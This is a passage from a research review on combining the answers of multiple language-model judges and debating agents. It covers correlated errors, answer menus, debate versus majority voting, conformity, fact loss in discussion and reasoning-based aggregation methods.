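If the judges are independent, requiring four approvals is best, because requiring all five would reject 67% of good items. Correlated judges are more likely to approve a good item together, so requiring all five rejects only 45%. They also approve bad items together more often, so the four-approval rule accepts 12% of bad items instead of 1.6%, and requiring all five becomes the better rule. A simple majority of the correlated judges is slightly worse than rejecting everything, which has a loss of 1.

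Li and Hai tested this on real votes. They estimated the models' error rates and correlations from half of the items and used these estimates to choose thresholds for the other half. They averaged the results over five values of κ, from 0.25 to 4, and multiplied the losses by 100.

| Rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Best threshold if errors were independent | 52.50 |
| Best threshold given the measured correlations | 50.77 |

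Allowing for costs and each judge's error rates provides 7.75 of the 9.48 units of total improvement, and allowing for correlations adds only 1.73. The correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases, so many of those changes must have made little difference. Correlations were more useful for predicting how well a panel would do. Predictions that included them accounted for 97% of the variation in losses, compared with 84% for predictions that assumed independence.

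Larger panels brought only modest gains. Increasing the panel from 3 different judges to 25 reduced the loss by about 21% in claim checking, 13% in code review and 11% on popular misconceptions, but raised it slightly in arithmetic, where many small models did little better than chance.

### A menu without the right verdict

The list of allowed answers can cause different models to make the same error. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave three judges 150 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking benchmark, along with evidence that partly supported and partly contradicted each claim. The judges were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini. At first they could answer only that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. None of these answers is right when there is strong evidence on both sides.

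The majority gave a one-sided verdict ("supported" or "refuted") on 88.7% of the claims, slightly more often than Haiku did alone (84.0%). On 71% of them, all three judges gave one-sided verdicts. When Xu added "conflicting" as a fourth option, the majority's rate of one-sided verdicts fell to 18.7%.

The extra option probably explains only part of the fall. The four-option prompt also included guidance on when to use "conflicting", an instruction not to reduce mixed evidence to one side, and three examples. When Xu later tested four newer judges with a prompt that only listed the four options, they gave one-sided verdicts on 59–64% of the mixed claims, compared with 21–48% with the full instructions. Judges therefore need the right answer among their options, but listing it may not be enough.

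One of the remaining errors concerned the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but added a caveat about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel wrongly answered "refuted", with an average stated confidence of 96%.

Xu examined the votes behind 27 of the 28 remaining errors. In 14 cases all three judges had chosen the same side, and in 13 two judges had outvoted a third who declined to take a side. A stricter rule, which returned "conflicting" whenever any judge did, cut the rate of one-sided verdicts from 18.7% to 10.0%. But it lowered accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence from 78% to 67%, because a single mistaken "conflicting" vote could overrule two correct ones.

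Majority voting itself did not clearly make the problem worse. With three options, the panel's error rate was 4.7 points higher than Haiku's on AVeriTeC, but the two were equal on a second dataset. All these rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels for mixed evidence. Xu planned a human recheck of those labels but did not finish it.

Some judges could identify the conflict when Xu asked about it directly. In a separate conversation, Xu showed GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 the same evidence and asked whether it contained material support for both sides. Of the mixed claims on which each model had given a one-sided verdict, GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes and quoted passages from each side for 66%, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 62%.

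## Experiments in which agents talk before they agree

The agents in the panels described so far voted without seeing one another's answers. In a debate, each agent first answers alone, then sees what the others wrote and answers again, which completes one round. After one or more rounds, the system usually takes a majority vote of the latest answers.

Agents tend to agree more after this exchange. They may have shared information, as the two people who drew from Mongin's urn could have done, or merely copied one another.

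Copying greatly weakens agreement as evidence. Suppose five agents answer a question with two options, and each is independently right 80% of the time. If they don't talk, five matching answers have a likelihood ratio of 4⁵ = 1,024. If they compare answers and all adopt the most common one, they always agree, and their shared answer is right 94.2% of the time, which gives a ratio of about 16. If each agent instead repeatedly copies a randomly chosen member until all five match, the shared answer is right only 80% of the time, and the ratio is 4, the same as for one agent's answer.

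### Early claims for debate

Several groups reported in 2023 that debate made language models more accurate. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) cites work from that year by Du and colleagues, which found gains on factual questions and supported the idea of a "society of minds" whose members correct one another. But a gain over a single agent is weak evidence that the discussion helped, because a debate among five agents also collects five answers, which could improve accuracy even if the discussion had no effect.

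Some early papers reported that debate also beat a plain vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) suggest in *Debate or Vote* that part of this advantage came from how final answers were extracted from the agents' responses. They tested five copies of a small Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they extracted the answers with an earlier paper's program, debate scored 75.3% and a plain vote 67.0%. When they told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, the vote scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. The earlier program had missed many correct answers, so debate may have looked good partly because it produced answers that were easier to extract.

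### A model of debate as counting

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect little from debate. In their model, each agent has a positive weight for every possible answer. A round works as follows:

1. Each agent gives an answer at random. The probability of an answer is its weight divided by the sum of the agent's weights.
2. Each agent looks at the answers of its neighbours, meaning the agents it can hear, including itself.
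3. For each neighbour's answer, it adds 1 to the weight of that answer.
4. It answers again with the new weights.

In a simple example, five identical agents all hear one another. Each starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. If four of the five give the right answer, every agent's weights become 7 and 3, and its belief rises to 70%. If only one gives the right answer, the weights become 4 and 6, and belief falls to 40%.

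| Agents that answer correctly | Probability | Belief in the right answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 40% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 50% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 70% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 80% |

The average of the last column, weighted by probability, is exactly 60%, because good luck in the first answers strengthens the right belief, bad luck weakens it, and the two effects cancel.

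The same holds for any starting weights. Let *S* be the sum of an agent's weights, *p* its belief in the right answer and *n* the number of neighbours. The right answer starts with weight *pS*. If the neighbours' average belief is also *p*, they add *np* to it on average, while the total grows by *n*. The expected new belief is therefore

$$\frac{pS + np}{S + n} = p$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of its neighbours, which is true of identical agents that all hear one another. This condition can fail if some agents hear only part of the group. When the agents differ but all hear one another, Choi and colleagues show that the group's pooled belief can still be a martingale, provided every agent's weights have the same sum.

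The theorem concerns the average agent, and a vote can behave differently. In the example, a majority of the five first answers is right 68.3% of the time, but a majority of the second answers is right only 66.7% of the time. The same first answers influence all five agents, so errors in the second answers are correlated. If the agents had started with a 40% belief in the right answer, the same round would have raised the vote's accuracy from 31.7% to 33.3%. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that debate can never beat a vote, though the differences in this example are small.

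More importantly, the agents in this model only count answers, so a proof and a guess each add 1 to the count. The theorem describes what to expect if the reasons for an answer make no difference. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

### Debate compared with a plain vote

Choi and colleagues ran five copies of a model on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and choosing the better of two responses. The table gives average accuracy.

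| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds through a central agent | 65.5% | 60.9% |

In the last row, a central agent combined the others' responses each round. That did worse than asking one agent once.

The gap between voting and debate varied widely by task. On 100 arithmetic questions, the Qwen vote was right 99% of the time and the two-round debate 76%. Without those questions, Qwen's averages were nearly equal, at 73.4% for debate and 73.2% for voting, while Llama's vote still led by about 2.5 points. On medical questions, Qwen did slightly better with debate than with voting. With three GPT-4 agents, or five copies of a larger Qwen model, debate and voting mostly differed by less than a point.

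Under the model, the average agent's accuracy should stay constant over the rounds, and on many benchmarks it did. Qwen's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, went from 79.0% in the first round to 78.7% in the fifth. But on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The first listed round also seems to come after the agents had read one another's answers. On arithmetic, a Qwen agent working alone was right 81.4% of the time, while the average in that round was 54.0%. If the agents had read one another's answers by then, the largest fall happened before the listed rounds began, and debate lowered accuracy on arithmetic rather than leaving it unchanged.

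Simple rules reduced the damage. When agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority, Qwen's average after two rounds rose to 76.3%, still just below the plain vote. Choi and colleagues also tried an idealised rule under which an agent never abandoned a right answer, and accuracy reached 82.9% after five rounds. Nobody could use this rule in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer. Some of its gain is luck, since an agent that guesses again each round until it is right will improve without any discussion.

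### When talk can help

Counting votes is a poor way to combine arguments because it ignores how strong each one is. Suppose four agents offer weak arguments for a wrong answer, each twice as likely to turn up if that answer is true. A fifth offers a proof that is a hundred times as likely to turn up if the right answer is true. If the arguments are independent, together they favour the right answer by 100 to 2⁴, or about 6 to 1, even though the vote is four to one against it.

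In a 2025 model of debate by Hu and colleagues, debate can beat a vote if at least one agent starts with a response that fits the truth better than any alternative and the others update on it correctly. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) discusses this model alongside the counting model. The two models' theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about what agents do with a response.

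Yoa and colleagues conclude that agents should talk only when talking is likely to help. In their system, a lead agent answers alone and consults another only if the probabilities it assigned to the words in its answer show that it was unsure. They report accuracy comparable to ordinary debate, using about 1.3 times the resources of a single agent. Such a system will miss confident mistakes, which were common in Ding's audit of repeated sampling. Yoa and colleagues' proof that consulting helps also assumes that it does no harm when none of the consulted agents is right, which may not hold for agents that give in easily.

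#### Confidence that tracks correctness

Agents could also give more weight to confident answers. In the earlier example of five agents with weights of 3 and 2, right answers might come with more confidence, so that each counts 2 and each wrong answer counts 1. The expected belief in the right answer would then rise from 60% to about 68% after one round. If wrong answers were the more confident ones and counted double, it would fall to about 51%.

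Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, prove that expected belief in the right answer rises during debate if confidence is positively correlated with correctness. Language models often don't meet this condition without help. Xu's fact-checking judges, for example, were very confident in one of their wrong verdicts, and Wu and colleagues found that letting agents see one another's confidence brought only limited gains.

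Zhu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train agents to state their confidence accurately on a scale from 0 to 10, and to use other agents' scores. They ran five agents for five rounds on six benchmarks. Ordinary debate was less accurate than a plain vote, by 4.0 points on average for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.7 for Llama-3.1-8B. After training, debate was more accurate than the vote, by about 1.3 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama.

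Training could have improved the agents in other ways, so a better comparison is with agents that received similar training without the reward for accurate confidence. When both groups began from deliberately varied answers, the confidence reward added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. These gains are modest and depend on confidence remaining accurate on new kinds of questions, though Llama's largest improvements over the vote came on two benchmarks that the training had not used.

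#### Agents trained to criticise

An agent can also examine the arguments itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add this step to the counting model. After reading the others, each agent adds some weight according to its own private critique. Let δ be the extra weight that the critique gives the right answer, compared with dividing the same weight according to the agent's existing belief. The expected new belief is

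$$p + \frac{\delta}{S + C}$$

where *S* is the agent's total weight before the round and *C* is all the weight that the round adds.

In the running example, suppose the critique adds 2 units of weight and gives 1.6 of them to the right answer on average. Splitting them according to the existing belief of 60% would have given it 1.2, so δ is 0.4. With *S* = 5 and *C* = 5 + 2 = 7, belief rises by 0.4/12, from 60% to 63.3%. Even if δ stays the same, the next round adds only 0.4/19, because *S* has grown to 12. The agents also read more of the same text each round, so their errors become more correlated. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why debate often improves accuracy for a round or two and then reduces it.

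To make δ positive, they trained models to learn from disagreements among their own solutions. The model solved a problem several times, read two of its solutions, often with different answers, and earned a reward if its next answer was right. The table compares this training with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems. The figures are averages over four mathematics benchmarks, with five agents debating for one round.

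| Model | Training | Vote before debate | Vote after debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 32.8% | 33.6% | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-debate | 34.1% | 35.8% | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 52.8% | 52.9% | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Self-debate | 54.2% | 57.7% | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 54.2% | 53.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-debate | 56.7% | 61.6% | +4.9 |

This is good evidence that agents can learn to use one another's reasoning. It is weaker evidence that debate is worth the extra computation, because a one-round debate collects ten answers and the vote only five. Liu and colleagues took a vote among separate answers from the trained 8B model, using 32 answers per problem on three of the benchmarks and 4 on the other. That vote scored 65.0%, more than the debate. Nearly all of the 4.9-point gain also comes from three small competition sets, and the gain on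 MATH-500 was 0.2 points.

### Agents that give in

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested whether agents do better by debating than by revising their answers alone. They ran groups of ten identical agents, based on Qwen, Llama or Ministral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics and science questions. In the debate condition, each agent revised its answer twice after reading the other nine agents' answers. In the isolated self-correction condition, each agent received the same request to revise but saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether a longer prompt alone changed the results.

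Debate was never more accurate than isolated self-correction, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Consensus among the debating agents still reached up to 90.1%. In the most extreme setting, agents adopted the group's most common answer 85.5% of the time, and reading the output of two other agents was enough to produce high conformity. The measured rate at which other agents' reasons disrupted correct reasoning reached 70.0%.

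Adopting the most common answer is often sensible, since it is usually more reliable than one's own. The experiment also made persuasion difficult by cutting each agent's reasoning to about 140 tokens before passing it on, so agents may have seen the answer without the step that justified it. In the worst setting, accuracy was 32.3 points below the share of questions on which at least one agent had the right answer. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, which are likely in a group of ten.

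Discussion can mislead an agent even without a wrong majority. Bertalanič and Fortuna cite a study by Wynn and colleagues in which agents changed from right to wrong answers even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. In experiments with logic puzzles, Wu and colleagues found that majority pressure suppressed independent correction, though effective teams sometimes overturned a wrong consensus.

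In these experiments the wrong answers came from the agents themselves, so a hard question could both produce a wrong majority and make an agent unsure of its right answer. Planting the error avoids this problem. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a plausible falsehood about a news story and told it to take the opposite side from the rest. The other agents, all GPT-4.1, each held some of the true facts. The falsehood appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs, and 37.4% of the honest agents included it in their own conclusions. In the worst setting, 82.4% of the honest agents changed sides. Once the falsehood entered a discussion, only 12.6% of groups dropped it by the end.

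A single GPT-4.1 agent recognised every one of these falsehoods when it had the whole article. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because that agent was asked only to check whether the claim was misinformation, while the agents in the discussion had fragments of the article and no instruction to check anything. The experiment still shows that an error can spread from one agent to several without majority support, in which case an observer who counted the final supporters would be counting one source many times.

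### Facts that disappear

The main experiment by Wan and colleagues tracked true information instead. They divided 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories into short facts, and GPT-5 marked as critical the facts that could affect a judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and was assigned a yes or no position on a question about the case. The agents then discussed the case for three rounds. The table shows the share of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned when every agent could read every other agent's messages.

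| Model | Dilemmas, after round 1 | Dilemmas, after round 3 | News, after round 1 | News, after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.0% | 46.5% | 65.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 76.7% | 84.9% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.2% | 78.3% | 92.4% | 71.5% |

Before the discussion, the agents had mentioned nearly all of these facts. Rewriting alone explains some of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents revised their own statements three times without reading anyone else's, they lost 19.2% of the critical facts in the news stories, compared with 67.8% in discussion.

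The procedure made it easy to lose facts. After its first statement, an agent saw only the question, its own last statement and the other agents' statements, and had to write a single paragraph. Once a fact had dropped out of every statement, no agent could recover it. A system that kept the original documents in every prompt might lose far fewer facts.

The scores for individual agents overstate the loss of facts. In one example, an agent began with six facts about a woman who planned to let her boyfriend miss their holiday because he had not renewed his passport. By the end it mentioned two of them and one fact from another agent. Its retention score was 28.6% instead of 33.3%, because the measure penalises an agent for picking up new facts. However, the agent explained its change of mind by saying it was "shifting just a bit closer to the majority view".

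Instructions to be stubborn kept agents from agreeing but did little to preserve facts. Together, GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen preserved 59.8% of critical facts in news stories, close to the average of what the three models preserved separately. This result gives little reason to think that mixing models protects facts.

Wan and colleagues also report that the groups drifted towards the answer their underlying model gave when asked directly. The final majority matched that answer in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and on which agents could read which others. This is a moderate tendency, since two unrelated answers would match about half the time if yes and no were equally common. It could also reflect good sharing of information, because the model that answered directly was given the full background, and a group that pooled its facts perfectly would match it too.

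In moral cases where people strongly agreed and a single agent with all the facts gave the accepted judgment, the groups' majority was still wrong 19.2% of the time after discussion. Facts lost during discussion are one likely cause, but the agents also began with partial information and assigned positions, some of which were wrong. A vote before the discussion would help separate these causes.

### Deliberation without a right answer

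*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) tested groups of five agents on questions with no answer key. Its 12 topics came from real citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public discuss a policy. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents deliberated in 1,320 of the 1,980 runs. In the other 660, they completed the same survey twice without talking, to measure how much their answers changed without discussion.

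The survey asked agents to rate statements about the issue and rank possible policies. Flechtner then measured whether the agents' preferences fitted their reasons. For each pair of agents, one correlation shows how similar their ratings are and another how similar their rankings are. The score for a group is

$$1 - 2 \times (\text{average difference between the two correlations})$$

If the correlation between two agents' ratings is 0.5 and the correlation between their rankings is 0.2, the difference is 0.3 and the score is 0.4. A group can score 1 despite sharp disagreement, as long as its members differ about the reasons as much as they differ about the policies. The score therefore measures neither agreement itself nor truth.

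Human assemblies improved by about 0.099 on this scale. Agents improved by only about 0.029, even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, and the 95% confidence interval included zero. They did best on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia (about 0.24), and got worse on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden. Their discussions nevertheless scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of respect, justification and engagement, compared with 2.98 for a human assembly. A polite, well-argued transcript is therefore poor evidence that the participants have connected their reasons to their conclusions.

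The agents also disagreed less than the human participants to begin with. Before any discussion, their survey answers were on average about a third as far apart. After deliberation, the people's answers were closer together and the agents' were slightly further apart, so the agents' final agreement was mostly present from the start. Much of this may come from the design, since most groups consisted of one model with the same instructions and with randomness turned off. Five such agents should answer almost identically until they read different parts of a conversation.

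In a smaller pilot of 60 deliberations, Flechtner gave agents different values based on those of real participants. With these values, the agents' initial answers were further apart than people's, but the score didn't improve. The agents came to agree more about the reasons but not about the policies, whereas people had converged on both, and more on the policies. The pilot covered only three topics and two models, so it is better treated as a reason for further tests than as a general finding about agents.

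### Records that separate persuasion from copying

Five matching final answers don't show how the agents reached them, so an observer also needs each agent's first answer, given before reading the others', and its answer after every round. The record should also show which messages each agent had read when it changed its answer.

Counting corrections and new mistakes doesn't show whether agents responded to each other's arguments, because conformity alone can produce more corrections than mistakes. Suppose three agents are independently right 80% of the time on questions with two options. After they compare answers, any agent that is outvoted joins the majority 80% of the time, regardless of the arguments. Two-to-one votes for the right answer are four times as common as two-to-one votes for the wrong one, so an agent corrects a mistake on 30.7% of questions and abandons a right answer on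 only 7.7%. The average agent's accuracy rises from 80% to 87.7%, even though no agent has responded to an argument and the majority's answer is no more accurate than before.

It is more informative to compare outvoted agents that were right with outvoted agents that were wrong.

| | Agents that follow numbers | Agents that weigh arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Outvoted and wrong: changes to the right answer | 80% | 80% |
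| Outvoted and right: changes to the wrong answer | 80% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio of a unanimous answer after talk | 9.7 | 30 |

The ratios assume that agents in the majority never change their answers. Both are below 64, the ratio for three matching answers given separately, because discussion turns some split votes into unanimous ones. But unanimity is about three times as strong as evidence when a correct minority usually holds out. If a lone dissenter with a good argument can also persuade the other two, the majority itself becomes more accurate. Such a reversal is good evidence that the argument had some effect, because the dissenter was outnumbered.

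The puzzles that Wu and colleagues used make these comparisons possible. Each character in a puzzle always tells the truth, always lies or may do either, and the agents must work out which. Each agent first assigns roles to all the characters on its own. The agents then discuss one character at a time, and after each discussion every agent decides whether to change its assignment. Because logic determines the solution, researchers can check both the answers and the arguments. Valid reasoning was the best predictor of improvement in these debates, as one would expect if agents respond to arguments at least some of the time.

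Researchers can use control runs to measure what the arguments add. One group of agents can read the other agents' answers with their reasons, and a second group can read only the answers. If outvoted agents change their answers equally often in both groups, the reasons had little effect. A third group should reconsider without seeing any other agent's answer, as in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, because some agents would have changed their answers anyway. For questions without a known answer, researchers can plant a valid argument in some runs and a flawed one in others, keeping the conclusion and the number of supporters the same. Agents that only copy will accept the conclusion equally often in both sets of runs.

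## Experiments that compare agents' reasoning as well as their answers

A system can compare the written reasoning of agents that never confer, which avoids the loss of facts that Wan and colleagues found in discussions. If reasoning helps to tell true agreement from false, a system that uses it should be right more often than one that only counts answers. In experiments from 2026, systems that used reasoning were usually more accurate, but only by a few percentage points, and nearly all of the gain came from questions on which the agents disagreed.

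### Written reasoning is not a list of premises

In voting theory, every voter judges the same premises. The premise-based procedure requires dividing the propositions into premises and conclusions, which Slavkovik notes is not always possible. Language models, by contrast, choose their own reasoning steps. In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) merged equivalent steps from 12 runs on each question. The best-supported line of reasoning for an answer typically shared only 29% of its steps with another line that led to the same answer.

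In one example, a physics question from GPQA, four runs calculate the probability of a measurement from an inner product and four from a ratio of lengths. For a simpler version, suppose the system's state is the vector (1, 2), and we want the probability of the outcome in the direction (1, 0). On the first route, an agent divides the vector by √5 to give it length 1, takes the inner product with (1, 0), which is 1/√5, and squares it to get 1/5. On the second, it projects the vector onto the direction, which gives (1, 0), and divides the squared length of the projection (1) by that of the original vector (5). An agent that forgot to scale the vector would go wrong only on the first route, so agreement between the routes is evidence against that mistake, but not against a misreading of the vector, which would make both answers wrong.

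Steps also depend on one another. An early mistake can make every later step wrong, so ten faulty steps may contain only one independent error.

The written steps may also not be what produced the answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tests this by forcing a model to answer before it has finished reasoning and by reading an answer from its internal activity. When DeepSeek-R1 had barely started on GPQA questions, at least one of these methods gave the right answer on at least 60% of them. Two random guesses among four options would include the right one 44% of the time. The model therefore seems to settle some answers before it writes the steps that appear to justify them. Agreement between agents on those steps would add little evidence beyond their agreement on the answer.

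### Judges that mark faulty steps

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked panels of judges to find the faulty steps in 200 solutions to hard mathematics problems. People had already marked about 780 of the roughly 1,860 steps as faulty. Each judge first examined the solution alone, with instructions to mark any step that contained an error or built on one. The researchers then combined the marks in several ways, including a discussion whose moderator saw the judges' arguments but not the solution.

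The table compares a panel of five different open models with three runs of one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Precision is the share of marked steps that were faulty, and recall is the share of faulty steps that the judges marked. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of sound steps left unmarked, so random marking would score 50%.

| | Five models: balanced accuracy | Precision | Recall | Three runs: balanced accuracy | Precision | Recall |
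|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 71.9% | 85.0% | 50.3% | 74.1% | 85.0% | 55.3% |
| Majority vote on each step | 68.0% | 92.5% | 38.2% | 73.4% | 87.2% | 52.4% |
| Any judge's mark counts | 79.4% | 74.2% | 78.5% | 80.7% | 80.8% | 74.1% |
| Moderated discussion | 81.0% | 78.3% | 77.4% | 82.5% | 80.8% | 78.6% |

A majority vote on each step did worse than the best single judge because most judges miss more faults than they find. They rarely mark a sound step, so a mark is much stronger evidence than its absence. One run of gpt-oss-120b marks about 54% of faulty steps and 7% of sound ones, so a mark multiplies the odds of a fault by about 8, while the absence of a mark only halves them. About 42% of all steps are faulty. If the three runs were independent, a step that only one of them marked would still have about a 59% chance of being faulty, but a majority vote would pass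 it as sound.

The five judge models also overlooked many of the same faults. If they had missed faults independently, together they would have found about 93% of the faulty steps, but they found 78.5%. All five failed to flag a fault only about 3.7 times as often on sound steps as on faulty ones, so their agreement is weak evidence that a step is sound.

Most of the improvement over a single judge came from pooling the marks. It is unclear how much discussion added, because the judges reread the solution each time they spoke and Wang and colleagues did not compare discussion with a panel of judges working separately that used as much compute. On DeltaBench, a second set with 1,226 longer pieces of reasoning, three runs of gpt-oss-120b had a balanced accuracy of 61.7% with pooled marks and 61.6% after discussion, while single runs scored 59.4% to 60.5%.

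In a further experiment, a panel of four open models checked 1,920 solutions to problems from the 2026 AIME competition. Another model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had written the solutions, 64 for each problem.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No fault reported | 1,031 | 12 |
| At least one fault reported | 505 | 372 |

Solutions without a reported fault had the right answer 98.8% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 21. Solutions with a reported fault were still right 57.6% of the time, and nobody checked how many of those faults were real. The panel also reported 254 unfinished solutions, so it may have been easy to spot many of the wrong answers without following the reasoning. The experiment shows that inspecting reasoning can separate right answers from wrong ones. It doesn't show that inspection works better than a vote, because the researchers didn't test whether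 a vote among the 64 answers to each problem would have identified the wrong ones equally well.

### Examining the points where agents diverge

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* compares agents' reasoning by merging it into a tree. At each fork, a judge reads the last shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses a branch.

In one example, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has eight. One agent adds the two kinds of slices together before converting them to pizzas, and another counts an extra person. The judge rejects both branches and keeps the one that converts each kind separately, which gives 36/12 + 24/8 = 6 pizzas.

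The paper tested the method on the output of four multi-agent systems. For one system, in which agents debated, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 56.3% with a majority vote, 55.9% with an ordinary judge and 59.9% with the tree method. The tree method's advantage was largest on questions where the majority was wrong but some agent was right. On those questions in GSM8K, the tree method recovered the right answer 65.4% of the time and the ordinary judge 6.7%. On those in AMC, a harder set of competition problems, the figures were 81.8% and 72.7%. The tree method also kept more of the majority's right answers than the ordinary judge did, 97.3% against 89.6% on GSM8K.

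Part of this advantage may come from training, because the researchers trained the tree method's judge to choose branches that led to answers known to be correct. Two sets of factual questions separate the effects. Three agents answered each question, and every method chose among the same three answers.

| | MuSiQue | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 29.8% | 59.9% |
| Ordinary judge | 30.5% | 58.5% |
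| Tree method, untrained judge | 32.3% | 60.9% |
| Tree method, trained judge | 34.2% | 63.4% |

Even without training, examining the forks beat a majority vote by 2.5 points on MuSiQue and 1.1 on TriviaQA. Training added another 1.9 and 2.4 points, respectively.

The method left unanimous answers unchanged, and those were right 37.6% of the time on MuSiQue and 77.1% on TriviaQA. Unanimous mistakes made up about 36% of the majority vote's errors on MuSiQue and 27% on TriviaQA. Adding the errors where the agents disagreed but were all wrong raises those shares to 83.1% and 76.2%. No method of choosing among the agents' answers could have corrected these errors, because none of the answers was right.

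A related method shows how hard it is to credit such gains to comparing reasons. In *Beyond Answer Voting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) lined up conflicting claims from three runs and asked a larger model which claim was right, without showing it the runs' final answers. In one problem, 30 bees leave a hive, 15 return and 60 more leave, and the question is how many are still outside. The runs gave 90, 15 and 75. The larger model found that the first run had failed to subtract the 15 returning bees, and the system changed its answer from 90 to 75.

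Across five benchmarks, this method raised average accuracy from 72.1% to 72.7% for a Qwen model and from 66.2% to 66.6% for a Llama model. On a sample of 160 questions, the full method got 118 right, a version that did not map how the claims depended on one another got 117, and the plain vote got 116. The small overall gain may therefore come from consulting a larger model. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) addresses this more directly by comparing three grounds for changing a vote: more reasoning by the same model, reasoning by a helper model, and the results of running programs.

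### Counting support for each step

The method in *Reasoning Consensus* comes closer to a vote on premises. Four small models from different developers each answer a question three times, and the system merges equivalent steps from the 12 runs. A basic fact has a weight equal to the share of runs that state it. For any other step,

$$\text{weight} = \text{share of runs that state it} \times \text{average weight of its premises}$$

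If runs derive the same step from different premises, the formula uses the best-supported set of premises. The system weights the final answers by the same rule and chooses the one with the greatest weight. This still differs from a premise-based procedure, because the number of runs that give an answer directly affects its weight.

Across seven benchmarks, the method was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote on the same runs. In 4,857 comparisons, it corrected 110 of the vote's errors and introduced 91 new ones. Its advantage was larger on tied votes, where it was right 49.4% of the time, compared with 40.9% for a random choice between the leading answers, a difference of 8.5 points (95% interval 0.4 to 16.9). Since a tied count doesn't favour any of the leading answers, this is the clearest sign in these experiments that shared steps are evidence in their own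 right, although only 5.3% of votes were tied.

The formula can also penalise agreement by different routes, which may be the stronger kind. Suppose all 12 runs start from the same facts. Seven reach the right answer, three through one intermediate step, two through a second and two through a third. The other five reach a wrong answer, all through a single step. The right answer's weight is 7/12 × 3/12 ≈ 0.15 and the wrong answer's is 5/12 × 5/12 ≈ 0.17, so the wrong answer wins despite having fewer votes. This may explain why the method did not beat voting on puzzles about stories, where Parulekar and colleagues found that correct runs tended to take different approaches.

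Counting steps doesn't correct a shared misreading either. One question is whether Alice is related to Bob under a tax law that covers a child of the taxpayer's brother or sister. Alice is the daughter of Bob's brother, so the answer is yes. Eight of the 12 runs wrongly took Alice to be the taxpayer and answered no, so the mistaken step has twice the support of the correct one. The merged reasoning still lets readers find the step that the two answers depend on. In a study with 18 participants, they found such steps about as accurately from the merged reasoning as from the separate runs and a tally of votes, but took a median of 3.4 minutes instead of 5.1.

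### Votes on claims and rubric items

Free-form reasoning lacks a fixed list of points to check, but systems that grade answers often provide one in a rubric, which lists the points a good answer should satisfy. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), experts break the correct answer into separate assertions, and three judges vote on whether a system's response states each one.

Voting on smaller items doesn't remove errors that a model repeats in most runs. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had gpt-oss-120b judge items about programming tasks nine times each. The majority vote was right on only 80.2% of the items. If an answer had to satisfy five such items and errors were independent, the vote would be right about all five only a third of the time, though some of its mistakes would not change the overall verdict.

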